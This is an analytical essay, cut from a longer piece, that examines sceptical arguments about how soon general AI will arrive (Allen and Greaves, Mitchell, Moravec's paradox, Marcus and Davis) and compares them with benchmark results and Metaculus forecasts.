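| Long chats with language models | Use details spread over several messages as well as the same details in one (2025) | No | Average loss shrank from 39% to 33% in newer models | Answering too early; lasting memory |
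| Brooks's predictions | Conversational agent with long-term context, deployed in 2025 (2018) | Roughly, on the literal wording; not by his later standard | About three years after ChatGPT | Memory that changes the model itself |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge | Eight disaster-site tasks in about an hour, with remote operators (2015) | Yes, by three teams; not without operators | 18 months from first trials to finals | Hardware; decisions without an operator |
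| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee (2016) | No | From 20 minutes per towel to under two minutes per T-shirt in 12 years | Variety of clothes; grippers |
| Household robots | Finish three chores in unfamiliar homes (2026) | In 56% of attempts | No shared measure over time | Reliability; touch; robot data |
| Tests based on children's abilities | Chollet's grid puzzles (2019) | Yes, 98% | From 34% to 75.7% in six months | Learning from little data; combining skills |

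How long AI had struggled with a task was a poor guide to how fast it would improve. Programs did badly at Turing's game for about seventy years, but GPT-4.5 succeeded two years after GPT-4-Turbo failed. Robots have improved gradually at folding cloth since 2010.

The obstacles also differ, and progress on one may not help much with another, so drawing a single conclusion about general AI from all eight cases is risky. Sceptics have nevertheless done so in at least four ways.

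### Slow progress will continue

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to outrun all human abilities by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps, which come down to four:

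1. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Progress on all three is too slow and irregular to succeed by 2045.
4. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

Their main reason for the third step was what they called the complexity brake. In passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they argued that people need increasingly specialised knowledge as they study a natural system more deeply, so brain science would tend to slow down as it advanced. They also claimed that nobody could create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

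That last claim has not held up. Cannon (2011) replied the same month, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that people can simulate systems they don't understand, for example by scanning them. Nobody has scanned and simulated a human brain, but developers trained networks to predict text, and the networks learned to converse without anyone first working out how people do it. Allen and Greaves had allowed for building something from scratch, but they overestimated how much understanding it would take.

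Allen's example of missing common sense is also out of date. He pointed out that AI could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* replied that once a program could do this, strong AI would probably not be far off. Language models now make such inferences easily. Unless general AI is close, the example was a poor milestone, even though people on both sides of the argument had accepted it as one.

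AI Impacts raises the more basic objection that slow progress and a long way to go are not enough to predict a date without measurements of both the speed and the distance. The economist Robin Hanson tried to measure them in 2012. According to *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), he asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, and extrapolated their answers to get an estimate of a century or longer. If the experts had said a tenth of the way, for instance, the other nine tenths would take another 180 years at the same pace.

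This calculation assumes a steady pace. On the first set of Chollet's puzzles, the best score rose by about 3.5 percentage points a year between 2020 and June 2024. At that rate it would have reached 75.7% around 2036, but it did so in December 2024.

Erdil, who wrote his essay for Epoch AI, accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level, but not for tasks it cannot do at all. His best example is the researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do. The list did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

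For tasks AI still can't do, Erdil takes the human brain as proof that a solution exists. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 30 years of life is roughly 10²⁴ operations of training. Developers can already match both numbers, and on most tasks they have as much data as a person gets, but they still lack an equally good learning algorithm.

Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, by Erdil's reckoning, while the whole field of AI had used perhaps 10³⁰. He treats each of the 15 powers of ten in between as equally likely to contain the answer. He expects the field's total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of them, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is

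3 / 15 = 20%

He halves this to allow for mistakes in the model. He then argues that the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The 20% estimate is fragile. The same method would give 30% if the answer had to lie below 10⁴⁰, and it is unclear how much of the computation companies buy counts as a search for better algorithms. Robots are an exception to the point about data, since a child handles objects for thousands of hours with sensitive skin and no company has comparable data. Even a 20% chance by 2030 means that general AI will probably arrive after 2030.

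Sceptics can also reply that anyone predicting a sudden breakthrough in 1970 or 1990 would have been wrong, which is a fair warning about arguments that fit any level of performance. But the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations only around 2023, so at least one of Erdil's conditions is new.

It is possible to estimate roughly how much confidence decades of failure justify by themselves. Laplace's rule of succession applies when somebody knows only that *n* years have passed without a success. The chance of a success in the next *m* years is then

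*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research got its name at a workshop in 1956, 70 years ago, so the rule gives a 10/81 chance of general AI in the next ten years, or about 12%. The rule assumes an even chance of success in the first year, which was far too generous, so a sceptic can reasonably go lower. But a commenter in *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* puts the chance of general AI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. To get that low with a version of the same rule, someone would have to start with a chance of only about 1 in 100,000 for 1956, so such confidence must rest on something other than the record of failure.

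### Child-level skills must come first

Other sceptics start from developmental psychology. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues along these lines:

1. General AI needs common sense.
2. Common sense depends on the core knowledge that infants have, and on the ability to form abstract concepts and analogies.
3. Nobody knows how to give machines these things.
4. So general AI may be a long way off, whatever machines achieve in narrow areas.

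Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives no date for general AI and mainly criticizes the confidence of people who do. Brooks's goals for machines with the abilities of children aged two to eight reflect a similar view. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has often said that AI systems understand the physical world less well than a cat does.

The record gives little support to the idea that these skills must come first. Machines have acquired many adult skills without the childhood ones that come before them in people. In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could write working code but did only slightly better than guessing at spotting physically impossible events in videos.

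Child-level skills may still be necessary. Suppose general AI requires *n* abilities and machines acquire ability *i* in year *T*ᵢ. General AI then arrives in

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

so the slowest ability sets the date. If that ability is dexterity, better mathematics does not by itself bring general AI any closer. Mitchell quotes a comparison by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus that makes a similar point. He likened claims of steady progress in AI to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

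But the formula does not show that the slowest ability will take long. Progress on one ability can also speed up progress on another. Robots already recognise furniture using networks trained on web images, and AI that writes software can help the engineers who build robots.

The answer also depends on which abilities are on the list. People who count only desk work would leave out dexterity, and the slowest ability to develop might then be lasting memory.

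Mitchell answers this with evidence from neuroscience, psychology and linguistics that people's abstract concepts depend on their bodies. Everyday language is full of physical metaphors, for example, and abstract thinking seems to use parts of the brain's system for sensing and moving. This answer is stronger than insisting that robot skills count, because if all intelligence depends on a body in this way, a system without one will fail at office work too.

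Recent progress is evidence against the claim that machines need bodies to reach human abilities. Neural networks without bodies now hold conversations and solve research-level mathematics problems. They learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have benefited indirectly from that physical experience, and their poor results on some visual tests may show the limits of learning this way. Mitchell's evidence about people still stands, but it does not show that machines must develop the same abilities in the same way.

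A more recent version of the argument is about how children learn instead of what they know. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo was still preparing its cars for motorways and snow after millions of hours of driving. The comparison leaves out the about 93,000 waking hours the teenager has spent seeing and moving before the first lesson, but even with those included, the teenager has had far less experience than the cars.

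The essay also doubts that language models can learn a new idea from a few examples in a prompt, because models with that ability should have been able to solve Chollet's puzzles. By July 2026 the best model had scored 92.5% on the second set of puzzles. The results now suggest that models can learn this way, although practice on similar puzzles may have raised the score.

Its point about learning on the job has held up better. A model's network normally stays the same after release, so everything current models do, in the essay's words, "they do in their first hour on the job". If general AI has to learn a job as people do, this is probably the best reason to think something important is still missing, though it is less clear that the missing part will take decades.

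### The oldest skills are the hardest

Mitchell also uses Moravec's evolutionary explanation of his paradox as a reason why AI is harder than people think. As an argument about general AI, it runs:

1. Evolution has worked on perception and movement far longer than on reasoning.
2. The longer evolution has worked on a skill, the harder it is to build into a machine.
3. Machines still cannot match people's oldest skills.
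4. So general AI, which must include them, is far off.

Moravec did not accept the conclusion that general AI is far off. In *Mind Children*, the book that contains the paradox, he predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would match the power of the human brain by 2030. His essay "When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?" (1998) explains a later version of the estimate, in which cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

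His calculation began with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and motion. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take

10⁶ × 10 × 100 × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, instead uses the number of connections in the brain to estimate that it performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. He notes that a single H100, a processor companies use for AI, has similar computing power, though it costs far more than $1,000. Moravec was therefore roughly right about when the hardware would exist. But robots still can't reliably make a bed, so Allen and Greaves were right that hardware would not be enough.

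Erdil amends Moravec's explanation. He argues that to be hard to reproduce, a skill must have evolved long ago and also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. In his view, age alone is not enough, because basic communication is old too, and computers exchange information much faster than people do. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have improved it much.

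He also shows why Moravec's idea that the brain encodes a billion years of experience isn't literally true. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times too little to specify them all. Evolution must have produced a good design for a brain that learns, and each child learns the rest. Engineers therefore need a learning method as good as a child's, or enough extra data to make up for a worse one.

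According to Erdil, old skills look easy because people differ little in them. Almost everyone walks well, but some mathematicians are many times as productive as others. A commenter objected that people think walking is easy because they have forgotten learning it, and that Olympic gymnasts are far better at movement than anyone else. Another replied that gymnastics is not an old skill in the relevant sense. A typical 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times the record, but would lose to a top chess player even with 4.5 times as much thinking time. This comparison illustrates the idea well, though it is loose because time measures different things in a race and a chess game.

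In December 2024, Erdil concluded that AI would take over parts of mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Results since then largely fit this prediction, although models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming when he wrote.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that there is a pattern to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting share prices. Researchers find the first group boring and the second hopeless, so they mostly discuss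 the tasks that fit the paradox.

This effect can be strong. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 100, difficulty for people is uncorrelated with difficulty for machines. But if researchers discuss all 50 tasks that fit the paradox and only 10 of the other 50, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.67, which makes the paradox look like a general rule.

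Narayanan is right that the paradox is a poor general law. The eight cases at the start of this section don't help establish one either, because they are well known mainly for giving machines trouble. But a sceptic doesn't need a general law. Selection explains why people notice that robots are bad at housework, but the weakness itself needs another explanation, and any definition of general AI that includes physical work would include housework.

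Narayanan's argument about vision is a stronger objection to Moravec's paradox. Object recognition used to be a standard example of the paradox, but performance rose sharply around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but they lacked the right processors. Narayanan therefore thinks the paradox offers "false comfort" to people who assume that robots will improve only slowly.

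He is not optimistic about general AI, though. He suspects that the important difference is between closed domains such as chess, where a program gets instant, accurate feedback, and open ones such as law, where nobody can quickly check millions of arguments. The next table compares this idea with the evolutionary one.

| Skill | Old in evolution? | Plentiful data or automatic scoring? | When machines became good at it |
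|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Yes | Yes, labelled photographs | From 2012–13 |
| Walking and balancing | Yes | Yes, simulation | Early 2020s |
| Typed conversation | No | Yes, text from the web | 2023–25 |
| Mathematics problems with checkable answers | No | Yes | 2025–26 |
| Handling cloth and unfamiliar objects | Grasping is old | No | Not yet |

Data and scoring explain these examples better than evolutionary age does. Machines became good at two of the oldest skills before they could hold a convincing conversation. Five examples picked with hindsight cannot establish a rule, and "good" is a loose standard, since some models that recognise objects well still miscount them. But if data is the main obstacle for robot hands, forecasts should depend on how quickly companies can collect it, which a skill's evolutionary age does little to predict.

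Brooks would answer that companies are collecting the wrong data, because video doesn't record touch. If he is right, training on the millions of hours of human video now available will not make robots good with their hands the way training on text made AI good at conversation. This is a better reason to expect a long wait than the age of the skill, and it is easier to test.

### Fluent performance hides missing competence

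In their book *Rebooting AI* (2019), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that people mistake progress on easy problems for progress on hard ones. Mitchell and Brooks make related arguments, which together run roughly as follows:

1. A person who passes a difficult test usually has the broad ability behind it.
2. A machine can pass by other means, such as a statistical shortcut in its training data.
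3. Impressive results therefore make machines look closer to general AI than they are.
4. So general AI is further off than it seems.

Mitchell blames the field's language for some of the confusion. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers who gave part of a program a name such as "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell extends this criticism to benchmarks. By 2021 the best programs outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation and similar tests, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But these tests covered only very limited versions of the skills in their names.

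Some of the sceptics' older examples no longer hold. Brooks (2017), in an essay against what he saw as hysteria about AI, discussed a program that correctly labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. A person who can do that also knows what shape a frisbee is and whether people can eat one, but the program could not answer such questions. Current models can do both. According to BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall*, Marcus complained that algorithms worked only on a narrow range of problems and needed a fixed goal and huge amounts of data. He is still right about the data, but the range of problems is no longer narrow.

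A similar change happened in mathematics. In August 2025, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* noted that models mostly solved FrontierMath problems "the wrong way", using an obscure theorem or a long brute-force calculation. A year later, Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem with a method similar to its author's.

Sceptics can reply that developers fix the weaknesses people have already pointed out, and that new tests keep finding others. Astra's drop from 100% to 39% on newer software vulnerabilities is a recent example. They have good reason to distrust a single high score. In the language of probability, a pass changes the odds that a system has the broad ability by the ratio

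P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability)

Suppose a person with the ability passes the test 90% of the time and a person without it passes 1% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 90, so someone who started with even odds can be 99% sure that a person who passes has the ability. If a machine without the ability can pass 45% of the time because it has practised on similar questions, the ratio is 2 and a pass raises the probability to only 67%.

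Low scores on a new test are also weak evidence about broad ability, though sceptics tend to trust failures more than successes. A machine may have an ability and still fail, as Kimi K3 did on many BabyVision puzzles until it could zoom in.

So the argument gives good reasons to discount evidence that general AI is near. Doing so leaves a forecaster less certain, but it isn't evidence that general AI is far away.

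### How the definition changes the date

On 26 July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was August 2028, and the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032.

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* gives an early wording of the weaker criteria, and Longterm Wiki summarises the stronger ones.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
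|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Good enough to win the Loebner silver prize | Two hours, with judges trying to expose the machine using text, images and audio |
| Physical skill | None | Assembling a model car from instructions |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of common-sense language; top quarter of students in SAT mathematics | 90% on average, and at least 75% in each subject, on a broad test of knowledge |
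| Other skills | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solving 90% of interview-level programming problems |

The language test uses sentences such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the system must work out what "it" refers to. In the weaker version, one system must do everything and be able to explain its answers, so four specialised programs bundled together would not qualify.

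The model car is the most obvious difference, but it can't explain the whole gap between the dates. The stronger version also requires a longer, harder Turing test and far more knowledge. The weaker version is stricter in one respect, because only its video game requires a system to learn through practice. A forecaster who considers continual learning the main obstacle might find the weaker version surprisingly hard.

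*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the weaker criteria because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. GPT-4.5 has since convinced most judges in five-minute games that it was human. But the criterion requires reliable success, and judges who knew more about language models might have identified it more often.

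The forecasts have also changed much more than the definitions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042, and about a year later to January 2026, which passed without such a system. A copy of the question page by Anthony (2020) shows that the median for the stronger version was June 2033 as of October 2025.

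By 26 October 2026, the medians on Metaculus had moved to September 2027 and November 2030. Both dates were later in July, and Astra's release probably explains some of the change. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. The changes show that forecasters respond to new results, which doesn't mean the latest dates are right.

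The October forecasts also had wide ranges. The middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the stronger version. The first range could begin in the past because the question's official answer is the date developers first described the system, even if judges decide much later that it qualified. About a quarter of that forecast's weight was therefore on systems that developers had already announced.

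Neither version covers everything people usually mean by general AI. Longterm Wiki cautions that a system could meet the stronger criteria without being independent enough to replace people in their jobs. The physical requirement is also narrow, since a model car has rigid parts and complete instructions. A robot could assemble one and still be unable to fold laundry or open an unfamiliar door. Metaculus' forecast of 2030 could therefore come true even if Brooks is right that robots in everyday use will still have poor hands after 2036.
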